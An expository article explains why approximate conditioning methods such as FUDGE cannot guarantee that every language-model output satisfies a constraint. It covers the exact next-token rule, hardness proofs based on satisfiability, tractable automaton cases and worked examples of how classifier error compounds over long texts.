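# Why approximate conditioning cannot guarantee that every output of a language model satisfies a constraint

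## How a language model's output is conditioned on a constraint

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a property it wasn't trained to produce, such as formality in a translation or a rhyme with the previous line of verse. Retraining a large model for each new property is expensive, so many methods leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities as it generates text. Typically, a small classifier estimates from the unfinished text how likely the finished text is to have the property. The method then shifts probability towards words that raise that likelihood.

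Conditioning a probability distribution on an event means restricting it to the cases where the event occurs, and these methods approximate that. Exact conditioning would never produce a text without the property, but the approximate versions sometimes do because of how a language model generates text.

### Sampling one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle starts again. It stops when the draw lands on a special end marker. The probability of a whole text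 x, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The base model is the model that defines p. Each single choice it makes is easy to inspect because the vocabulary is finite, but there are too many possible texts to list them all and remove those that violate the constraint. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only 20 tokens.

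Many systems sample from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and samples from the result. With k = 2, for example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used this scheme with k = 10 to write stories, on the grounds that unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and a model that has never seen such a mistake in training handles it badly. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) reports that truncated sampling of this general kind is a default or an option in the GPT series, Gemini and Claude. Truncation in these models is meant to improve the prose. In constrained generation, it saves computing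 time but has unwanted side effects.

### Constraints and the exact conditional distribution

A constraint is a yes-or-no property of a finished text. The function b(x) equals 1 if the text x satisfies the constraint and 0 if x violates it. Many desirable properties, such as formality, come in degrees and become constraints only once someone fixes a rule for which texts count. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used such a rule for rhyming couplets. Given the first line, the model had to supply a second line that a short program would accept: ten syllables in iambic meter, a perfect rhyme according to a pronouncing dictionary, and closing punctuation. Shakespeare's second lines passed only 45 per cent of the time, because he uses loose rhymes, runs syllables together and uses words that the dictionary lacks. A guarantee that b(x) = 1 for every output therefore ensures that every output satisfies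 the rule, but not that it is good verse.

What should the output look like, given p and b? Satisfying the constraint is too weak a demand by itself. A program that prints the same valid sentence forever satisfies it, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out. They ask in addition that the output distribution stay as close as possible to the base model's, and this leads to the exact conditional distribution:

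g(x) = p(x) b(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) b(x) over all texts

Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint, and g exists only if Z is above zero. The formula sets the probability of every violating text to zero and multiplies the probability of every other text by 1/Z, so a valid text that was three times as likely as another remains three times as likely.

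"As close as possible" has a precise meaning here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far a distribution q departs from p, as the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from q. Take any q that produces only valid texts. On those texts p(x) equals Z × g(x), and substituting gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) + log(1/Z)

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖g) is zero only when q equals g, so g is the closest distribution to the base model among all those that never violate the constraint. KL(q‖g) is also one measure of a method's distortion, which is how far its output distribution is from the one exact conditioning would produce. The program that prints one sentence forever never violates the constraint, but its distortion is usually very large.

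### The exact next-token rule

The formula for g assigns a probability to a finished text. It does not say which token to write next. For that one needs the completion probability: for a prefix s, let h(s) be the chance that the base model, continuing from s, ends with a text that satisfies the constraint. Before the first token, h equals Z. For a finished text, h equals b(x), since nothing remains to chance. At any point in between, h(s) is the average of the completion probabilities one token later:

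h(s) = sum over tokens v of p(v | s) × h(sv)

where sv means the prefix s with the token v appended.

Now suppose that the base model has written s and that the final text will turn out to satisfy the constraint. How likely is v as the next token? The chance that v comes next *and* the text ends up valid is p(v | s) × h(sv). Dividing by the chance that the text ends up valid at all gives

p(v | s, constraint satisfied) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

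Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove this rule for outputs that must belong to a formal language, such as a programming language. They identify it as a discrete version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, and by the averaging identity it equals the sum of the numerators. The rule therefore multiplies each token's probability by the completion probability after that token, then rescales the results to sum to one.

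In a small example from Alpay and Senturk, only two texts are valid, "a" and "ba". The base model starts with a with probability 0.6 and with b with probability 0.4. After a, it stops immediately with probability 0.1. After b, it reaches "ba" and stops with probability 0.01. So h(a) = 0.1, h(b) = 0.01, and Z = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. Under the exact rule, the first token is a with probability 0.06/0.064, about 0.94, and b with probability about 0.06. Starting with b is still allowed, but it is now improbable because the base model so rarely reaches a valid ending from there.

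Does choosing tokens this way, one after another, really reproduce g? Multiply the steps for a whole text x, writing h(start) for the completion probability before the first token:

[p(x₁) h(x₁) / h(start)] × [p(x₂ | x₁) h(x₁x₂) / h(x₁)] × … × [p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) h(x) / h(x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Every h in a numerator, except the last, cancels with the denominator of the next factor. This leaves p(x) × h(x) / h(start) = p(x) b(x) / Z = g(x).

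A text that violates the constraint has b(x) = 0 and therefore probability zero. The procedure also cannot get stuck partway through a text, because it picks only tokens with h(sv) above zero, and whenever h(s) is above zero, the averaging identity ensures that at least one such token exists. Exact conditioning would therefore guarantee that every output satisfies the constraint, without distortion or retries.

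All of this requires knowing h. If the constraint only fixes the opening words, the model can start from those words and continue. But for a constraint on the ending, such as requiring the last word to end in "-ing", computing h means summing over exponentially many continuations at every step. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, observe that practical systems instead use approximations such as heuristic search or local reweighting, and that the resulting samples are biased relative to the exact conditional distribution.

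### The "no c" task

For some toy problems, h has a simple formula. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem that makes claims easy to check by hand. The vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c. The base model writes texts of fixed length H and picks each token with probability 1/3, regardless of the earlier tokens. The constraint is that the text contain no c.

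If a prefix of length i contains no c, the remaining H − i tokens must all avoid c, so its completion probability h is (2/3)^(H − i). If the prefix contains a c, h is zero. Appending a or b to a prefix with no c leaves one fewer token that must avoid c, so h rises by a factor of 3/2. The exact rule therefore gives a and b probability 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2 each and c probability zero, which is equivalent to choosing between a and b with H independent tosses of a fair coin.

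The result is a uniform distribution over the 2ᴴ texts without a c, which is what g should be. The base model avoids c in only about 1.7 per cent of its texts at length 10 and about 0.03 per cent at length 20. A sampler that always returned a string of a's would satisfy the constraint every time, but it would distort the distribution by producing only one of the 2ᴴ texts that should be equally likely.

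### FUDGE, the standard approximation

When there is no formula for h, one can try to learn it. Yang and Klein's method, Future Discriminators for Generation (FUDGE), does this with a classifier and became a reference point for later work.

FUDGE trains its classifier on finished texts, each labelled 1 or 0 according to whether it has the desired property. It cuts every text after each token and gives each resulting prefix the label of the full text, so a formal sentence of ten tokens yields ten training examples, all labelled formal. A first word reveals little about formality because it can open both formal and informal sentences. The classifier does best to output the share of those sentences that are formal, which is an estimate of the completion probability. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the general recipe as regression on sampled completions. The estimate converges to the true value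 given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. In practice it falls short because data and model flexibility are limited and the optimization is imperfect.

The training texts also determine which probability the classifier estimates. The completion probability, h, depends on how the base model would continue a text. For couplets and topic control, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million passages generated by the base model, GPT2-Medium, so the classifier was trained to estimate the right probability. For formal translation, they trained on an existing English dataset about entertainment and music, so even a classifier that fit the dataset perfectly would estimate something other than h for the translation model.

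Generation then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The base model computes its probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. FUDGE keeps the 200 most probable tokens and discards the rest.
3. For each of the 200, the classifier takes the prefix with that token appended and outputs the estimated chance that the finished text will have the property.
4. FUDGE multiplies each token's base probability by its estimate.
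5. It divides the products by their sum, draws a token from the result and appends it.

The classifier is much smaller than the base model, so the 200 evaluations per token take little compute. If a constraint has several roughly independent parts, FUDGE can use a separate classifier for each and add their log-probabilities. The couplet task used three classifiers, for meter, rhyme and sentence ending.

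Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will satisfy the constraint, it can favour tokens that help only later. In one couplet, the line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense but come too early. FUDGE generated "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

FUDGE replaces h in the exact rule with a learned estimate and considers only 200 candidate tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Yang and Klein name both as reasons why FUDGE "cannot fully guarantee that all outputs possess the desired attribute". Under the exact rule, a violating text has probability zero because one of its factors is exactly zero. If the learned estimate is 0.0001 instead, the violation is rare but still possible. The 200 most probable tokens may also include none that leads to a valid ending. Rescaling then gives all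 the probability to tokens that lead to a violation, however small their scores were.

### What it can mean to satisfy a constraint

Most evaluations report an average satisfaction rate, which is the share of outputs, over some set of prompts, that satisfy the constraint. Yang and Klein, for example, report that 44 per cent of FUDGE's couplet lines passed their rule, while none of the base model's lines did. A method can average 99 per cent by satisfying the constraint on every output for 99 prompts and on no output for the hundredth. For this reason, Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, defines the violation probability separately for each input. Mohandas also warns that small risks accumulate under repeated use. If each output has a 1 per cent chance of violating the constraint, a hundred independent outputs have a 63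 per cent chance of containing at least one violation.

Kim and colleagues define a guarantee for every returned text as a condition on the output distribution q. Any text x with q(x) above zero must satisfy the constraint, written b(x) = 1. Even a violation rate of one in a million fails this condition. Their example is a ban on the word "bad". If one samples many texts from a model, throws out those containing the word and trains the model further on the rest, the model will use the word less often. But the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so the word can still appear.

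Rejection sampling meets the strict condition by drawing whole texts until a checker accepts one, then returning it. If the checker computes b exactly and the draws come from the base model, the returned texts follow the exact conditional distribution. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of draws has no upper limit.

Real systems limit the number of attempts, so they can guarantee only that any output they return satisfies the constraint, and they may return nothing. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm with such a limit. It draws a candidate from one of several models, accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the models, and returns nothing after R failed rounds. Its acceptance test compares models and does not check a constraint, so it is an example only of returning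 nothing when the limit is reached. With R = 0, the algorithm always abstains. A system that never answers meets this kind of guarantee, so the guarantee means little unless the abstention rate is reported with it. Commercial products offer something similar. In its documentation for *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises responses that always follow a format supplied by the developer, and lists safety refusals as a separate outcome that the developer's program can detect.

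The remaining option is to bound the violation rate statistically. Mohandas requires that, among the outputs a system returns for a given input, the probability of a violation stay below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. The method samples from the model until there is enough evidence to tell whether the input can meet the limit, and returns nothing if it cannot or if the samples run out. Filtering outputs by the model's confidence does not guarantee such a limit. If a model errs in 10 per cent of its outputs and assigns the same confidence to all of them, no confidence threshold brings the error rate below 10 per cent.

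*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected loss using a method close to the formula for g. The method conditions the base model on a high score from an imperfect judge of factual accuracy, in effect replacing b with a test that correlates with it. It uses a set of calibration prompts to choose a score threshold that keeps the expected loss below a target. If no other response to a prompt passes the test, the model can still give an "abstain" response, which always passes. The expected loss is an average over prompts as well as outputs, so the loss on a particular prompt can exceed the target.

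An upper limit computed from test counts is always higher than the observed rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) checked on test data whether configurations certified to keep their risk below a chosen level did so. Pooled over five random seeds, one of the 261 certified configurations failed, a rate of about 0.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.1 per cent. Testing more configurations would tighten that limit, but no finite number would bring it to zero, even if none failed. The same is true of a limit computed by counting violations among single outputs.

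## Complexity results: why the exact probabilities cannot be computed in general

The exact next-token rule needs the completion probability h after every candidate token, at every step. Written out in full, h(s) is a sum over all the ways in which the text could go on:

h(s) = sum over continuations c of p(c | s) × b(sc)

With a vocabulary of V tokens and r tokens left to write, the sum has up to Vʳ terms. The averaging identity does not shorten it, because it computes h as an average of V values of h one token later, each of which is an average of V more, and so on to the end of the text.

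Some long sums can be computed quickly. In the "no c" task, for example, a short formula replaces a sum over 3^(H − i) continuations. But complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, makes it very unlikely that a shortcut, even a much cleverer one, exists for every language model and every constraint.

### NP-hardness and #P-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. From here on, "efficient" means "running in polynomial time". Trying every setting of n on-off switches is not efficient, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

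The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) gives the example (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄). The assignment 1101 satisfies it, because A₁ = 1 makes both brackets true. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula, but finding one that satisfies it, or establishing that none exists, may mean searching through 2ⁿ candidates for n variables.

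P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. SAT is in NP and is also NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. A reduction from SAT proves that another problem is NP-hard. It efficiently translates any formula into an instance of that problem whose answer determines whether the formula has a solution.

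Nobody knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, blog post, 2026). The question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin discussed what an AI solution would put at risk in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, and hardness results rely on that assumption.

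The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether one exists. An efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem would let us efficiently count the solutions of every problem in NP.

### A language model that contains a formula

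Pachet and Roy prove that completion probabilities are #P-hard to compute by building a language model around a formula with m variables. The model's vocabulary consists of 0, 1, two filler tokens and the end marker. The model first writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which assign values to the variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end marker next. Otherwise it writes one of the two filler tokens, chosen at random, and then the end marker. The constraint is that the text have exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker.

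Take the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₂ or v₃). Each of the eight possible openings has probability 1/8:

| First three tokens | v₁ or v₂ | not v₂ or v₃ | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | true | filler |
| 001 | false | true | filler |
| 010 | true | false | filler |
| 011 | true | true | end |
| 100 | true | true | end |
| 101 | true | true | end |
| 110 | true | false | filler |
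| 111 | true | true | end |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the model ends at the fourth position with probability Z = 4/8. In general, Z equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Multiplying Z by 2ᵐ gives that number, so computing Z for every such model is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, and is therefore #P-hard.

The later values of h also come from counting solutions. One of the four assignments that begin with 0 satisfies the formula, and three of the four that begin with 1 do, so h(0) = 1/4 and h(1) = 3/4. Under the exact rule, the first token is therefore 1 with probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4. Even the first token's probability depends on how many solutions lie in each half of the table. Counting them by checking every row means checking eight rows for three variables, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

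The difficulty in this construction comes only from combining two easy parts. Computing the model's next-token probabilities takes one check of the formula, and a length limit is about as simple as a constraint can be. The same difficulty arises for other constraints that include a fixed length as a special case. Requiring exactly K syllables is equivalent to fixing the length if every token counts as one syllable. Filling a gap between a given opening and a given ending also includes this case, since the ending can be the end marker at a fixed position.

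The construction also shows that finding the model's most probable text is NP-hard. In the example, each satisfying assignment gives one text of probability 1/8, and each failing assignment gives two texts of probability 1/16, one per filler token. So if the formula has a solution, the most probable text contains a satisfying assignment.

Each formula gives a different language model, and the theorem applies only to algorithms that must work for all of these models. It therefore does not show that any particular model is hard to condition.

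### A fixed model and a fixed constraint

Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues removes that limitation by putting the formula into the text. It concerns autoregressive models, which, like the base model, compute a probability for each possible next token from the prefix. Such a model is efficient if this computation takes polynomial time in the length of the prefix, as it does in all standard architectures. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, some efficient base model and efficiently checkable constraint have an exact conditional distribution that no efficient autoregressive model can reproduce.

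The texts in the proof consist of a formula, a separator # and a string of bits that proposes a solution. One of the examples is

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) # 110

which is valid, whereas the same formula followed by 010 is not, because 010 makes the first bracket false. The base model can be very crude. It may produce random symbols, as long as every well-formed text has some positive probability. The constraint b checks the format and then checks the proposed solution, both in polynomial time. The exact conditional distribution g therefore consists of correctly solved formulas.

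Suppose an efficient autoregressive model had g as its output distribution. For any formula, we could append # and multiply the model's next-token probabilities along this prefix. The product would be positive if the formula has a solution, because at least one valid text would then begin with the prefix, and zero otherwise. This calculation takes polynomial time, so it would decide SAT efficiently, and P would equal NP. Likewise, the completion probability h after the separator is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

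The proof uses only the difference between zero and positive probabilities, so Kim and colleagues state a stronger version, that no efficient autoregressive model can even produce the same set of texts as g. This applies to reweighted decoding because a base model combined with an efficient prefix classifier is itself an efficient autoregressive model. For the base model and constraint in the proof, any such combination either sometimes violates the constraint or never returns some valid texts, however well the classifier is trained. The theorem holds even for methods that can set token probabilities to exactly zero.

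Kim and colleagues took the idea from Lin and colleagues, whose version also covers models that grow with the length of the text. It lets the number of parameters grow as any polynomial in the text length and places no limit on the data or computation used to find them. This requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that SAT cannot be solved efficiently even with the help of polynomially many stored values. Most complexity theorists believe this too. If it is true, the number of parameters must grow faster than every polynomial. An exponentially large lookup table would work, but nobody could store it for texts of useful length.

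Their proof shows that one next-token probability is enough to decide SAT. From any formula, they construct a second formula that always has a solution, but has one beginning with 1 if and only if the original is satisfiable. In the distribution over strings that consist of a formula followed by a solution, the token 1 therefore has positive probability after the second formula exactly when the original is satisfiable.

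### How far the theorems reach

These worst-case results show that at least one combination of model and constraint is hard, but others, such as the "no c" task, are trivial. Lin and colleagues leave open whether *most* efficiently checkable constraints behave like the one in their proof. Pachet and Roy point out that language models often miss a required syllable count by one, and describe such failures as consistent with their theorems. They are, but a model that did not estimate h at all would also miss the count, so the failures are weak evidence that everyday syllable counts are hard.

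Some bad cases are hard on average and hard to approximate. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors, where the factors are random primes. Conditioning gives essentially this distribution if a base model writes three random numbers and the constraint requires the last two to be primes, in increasing order, whose product is the first. This constraint can be checked efficiently. Cao and Vempala assume that every efficient factoring algorithm fails on at least 99 per cent of such products once they are long enough, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. The statistical distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. Under this assumption, the output of every efficient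 autoregressive model is at distance at least 0.99 from the target for long enough numbers, so almost everything the model writes would be wrong or atypical.

An ordinary program can nevertheless sample these texts easily, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Generating the texts left to right is hard because the product comes before the factors. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies samplers that can insert tokens anywhere in the text. These can write the factors and then put the product in front. So g can be easy to sample even when no left-to-right model can match it.

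Sampling can estimate h even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. If the base model completes a prefix 10,000 times, the share of valid completions estimates h with a standard error of at most 0.005, whatever the model and the constraint. This is accurate enough for most purposes when h is near 0.5, but not when h is tiny. If a formula with 50 variables has a single solution, then h at the start of Pachet and Roy's construction is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no valid text. The estimate is then zero, as it would be for a formula with no solution, and a strict guarantee requires distinguishing these two cases.

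This difficulty can arise even when no probability is exactly zero, as in a real language model. Lin and colleagues construct a distribution in which every text has a positive weight that is easy to compute, and prove that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can approximate all the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. This too is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about the errors of a classifier trained for, say, formality.

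The theorems also do not rule out methods that accept distortion. For example, a program that always prints the same formula with its solution satisfies the constraint in Kim and colleagues' proof. This no longer works if the user's prompt already contains the formula and the model has to supply the solution, because producing any valid text then requires solving SAT. Rejection sampling is another exception, since it does not require computing h. It takes two draws on average in the three-variable example, but would take about 10¹⁵ with one solution among 2⁵⁰ assignments. Kim and colleagues conclude that a strict guarantee with little distortion requires a sampling procedure of this kind during generation, and they build their own method, GUARD, on rejection sampling.

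### When exact conditioning is easy

Besides constraints on the opening words, exact conditioning is tractable when the model has a small memory and checking the constraint takes only a small memory. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on the last token or the last few. A regular constraint is one that a finite automaton can check. The automaton reads the text from left to right, is always in one of a fixed number of states, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state. With a Markov model and a regular constraint, h depends on the prefix only through the model's state, the automaton's state and the number of tokens left.

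Suppose, for example, that a model writes a and b. After an a, the next token is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. After a b, each has probability 0.5. The constraint is that a text of fixed length contain an even number of b's, so the automaton has two states, even and odd. With no tokens left, h is 1 for even and 0 for odd. With one token left:

- last token a, count even: 0.8
- last token a, count odd: 0.2
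- last token b, count even or odd: 0.5

If two tokens remain, the last token was *a* and the count is even, the averaging identity gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. Each further step back takes four such calculations. For 100 remaining tokens, about 400 calculations therefore replace a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) continuations.

The length constraint in Pachet and Roy's proof is regular too, so a regular constraint is not enough to make the exact probabilities efficient to compute. In their model, what comes next depends on all m bits of the prefix, which have 2ᵐ possible combinations. Modern language models also use the whole prefix, so the automaton's state and the last few tokens do not determine h. No general method is known for summarizing the rest of the prefix in a small number of states.

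### Approximate conditioning with nondeterministic automata

Some problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) proves such a result for hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed number of unobserved states and emits a token from each. With an ordinary automaton, the step-by-step method above gives the model's completion probabilities exactly. Sun and Meel allow nondeterministic automata, in which one token can lead to several alternative states. Such an automaton accepts a text if at least one of the paths the text can take ends in an approved state.

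Nondeterministic automata can be far smaller than deterministic ones. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs about 20 states to require that the twentieth token from the end be one of certain keywords. A deterministic one must track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, so it needs about 2²⁰ states, or roughly a million.

The drawback is double counting. Suppose the constraint is that "Alice" and "Bob" occur two positions apart. The text "Alice Bob Bob Alice" satisfies it twice, through the first and third words and through the second and fourth, so the automaton has two accepting paths for it. Adding up the path probabilities would count the text twice. Counting the accepted texts correctly is #P-hard, even if all texts are equally likely.

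Sun and Meel's algorithm estimates the sum from random samples. It works backwards from the end of the text and, for each pair of automaton state and hidden state, stores a random selection of valid endings. An ending's chance of selection is proportional to its probability under the hidden Markov model. At each step, the algorithm adds one token to the front of the stored endings. If an ending can arise through several automaton states, the algorithm keeps only the copy from the first of those states in a fixed order, so that it doesn't count the ending twice. The number of stored endings divided by the sampling rate then estimates the total probability of the valid endings. Taking medians over repeated runs makes a large error unlikely.

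The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. For any text of n tokens that the hidden Markov model can produce, the estimates for all its prefixes are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true completion probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem bounds the effect of using these estimates instead of the exact probabilities to reweight a language model's tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ, the statistical distance between the two resulting output distributions is at most n × ε, provided that decoding with the exact values never reaches a prefix from which every next token scores zero. The running time is polynomial in the text length, the numbers of states and 1/ε.

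The second bound is weak at the settings Sun and Meel used in their experiments. With ε = 0.1 and a text of 64 tokens, the longest they used, n × ε is 6.4, which gives no information because a statistical distance can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 at that length would require an ε of about 0.0008. Since the running time grows with 1/ε², the computation would take roughly 16,000 times as long. In the 232 of 500 test cases where Sun and Meel could compute the exact values by brute force, the largest relative error was about 0.003, much smaller than the tolerance of 0.1.

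Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use in practice. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, Sun and Meel cite a polynomial-time approximation whose running time grows with the 57th power of the text length.

More importantly for language models, the theorem does not limit how far the hidden Markov model's completion probabilities can be from the true h. Sun and Meel train the hidden Markov model to imitate a language model and use its completion probabilities in place of the language model's own. Their bounds cover only the error in estimating these substitute probabilities.

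## Mathematical analysis of classifier error

A trained prefix classifier makes the errors that remain after training, so the user cannot choose a tolerance ε for them. Their effect on the output depends on where they occur.

Write f(s) for the classifier's score on the prefix s. Reweighted decoding puts f where the exact rule has h, so it picks the next token v with probability

q(v | s) = p(v | s) × f(sv) / (sum over tokens w of p(w | s) × f(sw))

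A prefix is doomed if h(s) is zero, meaning the base model can no longer reach a text that satisfies the constraint, and viable otherwise. A positive score on a doomed prefix makes violations possible. A wrong score on a viable prefix changes how often each valid text appears, but it cannot cause a violation if every doomed prefix scores exactly zero and every viable prefix scores above zero.

A classifier that outputs 1 for every viable prefix and 0 for every doomed one would guarantee the constraint without estimating any probabilities. Every unfinished viable prefix has a possible next token that leads to another viable prefix, so the sampler never gets stuck, just as with the exact rule. It also never chooses a token that leads to a doomed prefix, so the finished text satisfies the constraint.

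If the classifier wrongly gives a viable prefix a score of zero, the sampler cannot produce any valid text that begins with it. If all the next tokens score zero, the sampler cannot continue. Pachet and Roy point out that for practical methods it is generally unknown whether every valid text can still be produced.

### Positive scores on doomed prefixes

Neural classifiers do not normally output exact zeros. A yes-or-no classifier usually ends with the sigmoid function, which converts a number z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is above zero for every finite z. The softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, also gives positive probabilities for finite scores, because it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Training can make z very negative for prefixes that cannot lead to a valid output, but z stays finite, so the classifier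 still gives those prefixes a probability above zero.

So if the sampler considers the whole vocabulary, q(v | s) is positive whenever p(v | s) is. A text's probability is the product of these factors, so every text the base model can produce remains possible, including every text that violates the constraint. A computer rounds extremely small probabilities to zero, but nothing ensures that it does so for all the prefixes that can no longer lead to a valid text, and only for those.

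The same argument applies to fine-tuning, which is why further training could not fully remove the banned word in Kim and colleagues' example. They conclude that PPO and DPO, two common methods of preference fine-tuning, cannot strictly enforce a constraint on their own.

In the "no c" task, suppose that the classifier correctly gives a and b equal scores but gives c 0.01 times that score instead of zero. The base model gives each token probability 1/3, so the chance of c at each step is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5 per cent. A text of 100 tokens avoids c with probability (2/2.01)¹⁰⁰, about 0.61, so about 39 per cent of such texts violate the constraint.

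The base model alone avoids c in 100 tokens with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in 10¹⁸. The classifier therefore makes valid texts more than 10¹⁷ times as likely, and the method still guarantees nothing. The violation rate also depends heavily on length:

| Score of c relative to a and b | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
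| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

The violation rate stays constant only if the score of c falls in inverse proportion to the length. The same compounding occurs in any task where each step has some chance of leading from a viable prefix to a doomed one. If that chance is at least d at every step, an output of n tokens satisfies the constraint with probability at most (1 − d)ⁿ. For many real constraints, the risk compounds less because few steps are dangerous. A rhyme, for example, depends mostly on the last word of the line.

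### Wrong scores on viable prefixes

Rohatgi and colleagues use the "no c" task to show what happens when the classifier makes no errors on prefixes that can no longer satisfy the constraint. Their classifier gives every prefix containing a c a score of zero. For other prefixes, it gives the correct score h if the prefix ends in b, and (1 + ε)h if it ends in a. With ε = 0.1, no score is off by more than 10 per cent.

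Reweighted decoding then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, about 0.524, and b with probability about 0.476. It never picks c, so every output is valid. Exact conditioning would pick a and b with equal probability, so the only difference is reweighted decoding's slight bias towards a. The statistical distance between the two output distributions is about 0.19 over 100 tokens and about 0.98 over 10,000 tokens, close to the maximum of 1. Fewer than 1 per cent of 10,000-token texts from exact conditioning contain more than 5,119 a's, compared with about 99 per cent of those from reweighted decoding.

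Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum. To keep the distance constant for texts 100 times as long, the classifier would have to be 10 times as accurate. At 10,000 tokens, valid texts in which at most half the tokens are a's make up slightly more than half of the exact distribution, but the biased sampler produces each of them at most about 1/85,000 as often as it should.

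Rohatgi and colleagues constructed that error by hand, but they also trained classifiers on this task from sampled texts. For the final token, they replaced the classifier with the exact constraint, so all the outputs were valid. Reweighted decoding still diverged from the exact conditional distribution, and it did so more than their own method, which can delete tokens. The gap between the two methods widened with length.

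A second example shows that a classifier can contain all the necessary information and still provide no guidance. The base model writes H random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target is a preference rather than a yes-or-no constraint, and each 1 in a text multiplies the text's weight by e (about 2.72). The exact rule therefore writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. For a preference, the average final weight of a prefix's continuations replaces h. The classifier gives each prefix the correct value for that prefix without its last token, so its scores are always one token behind.

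When the sampler compares 0 and 1 as the next bit, both have the same score, because they differ only in the token that the score leaves out. Reweighting therefore doesn't change the base model's output, which averages 50 ones in 100 bits instead of about 73. This happens even though every score is within a factor of two of the correct value.

In the "no c" task, the same delay would be worse. The three tokens would get equal scores, so the sampler would write c a third of the time. Only then would the scores of all continuations fall to zero, leaving the sampler with no token to choose. A late drop in the scores is useful only if the sampler can go back, which is why Rohatgi and colleagues let theirs delete tokens. They argue that training can produce such delays. For example, it is hard to train a network to compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, so where h depends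 on this, a classifier may be uninformative until a later token reveals the answer.

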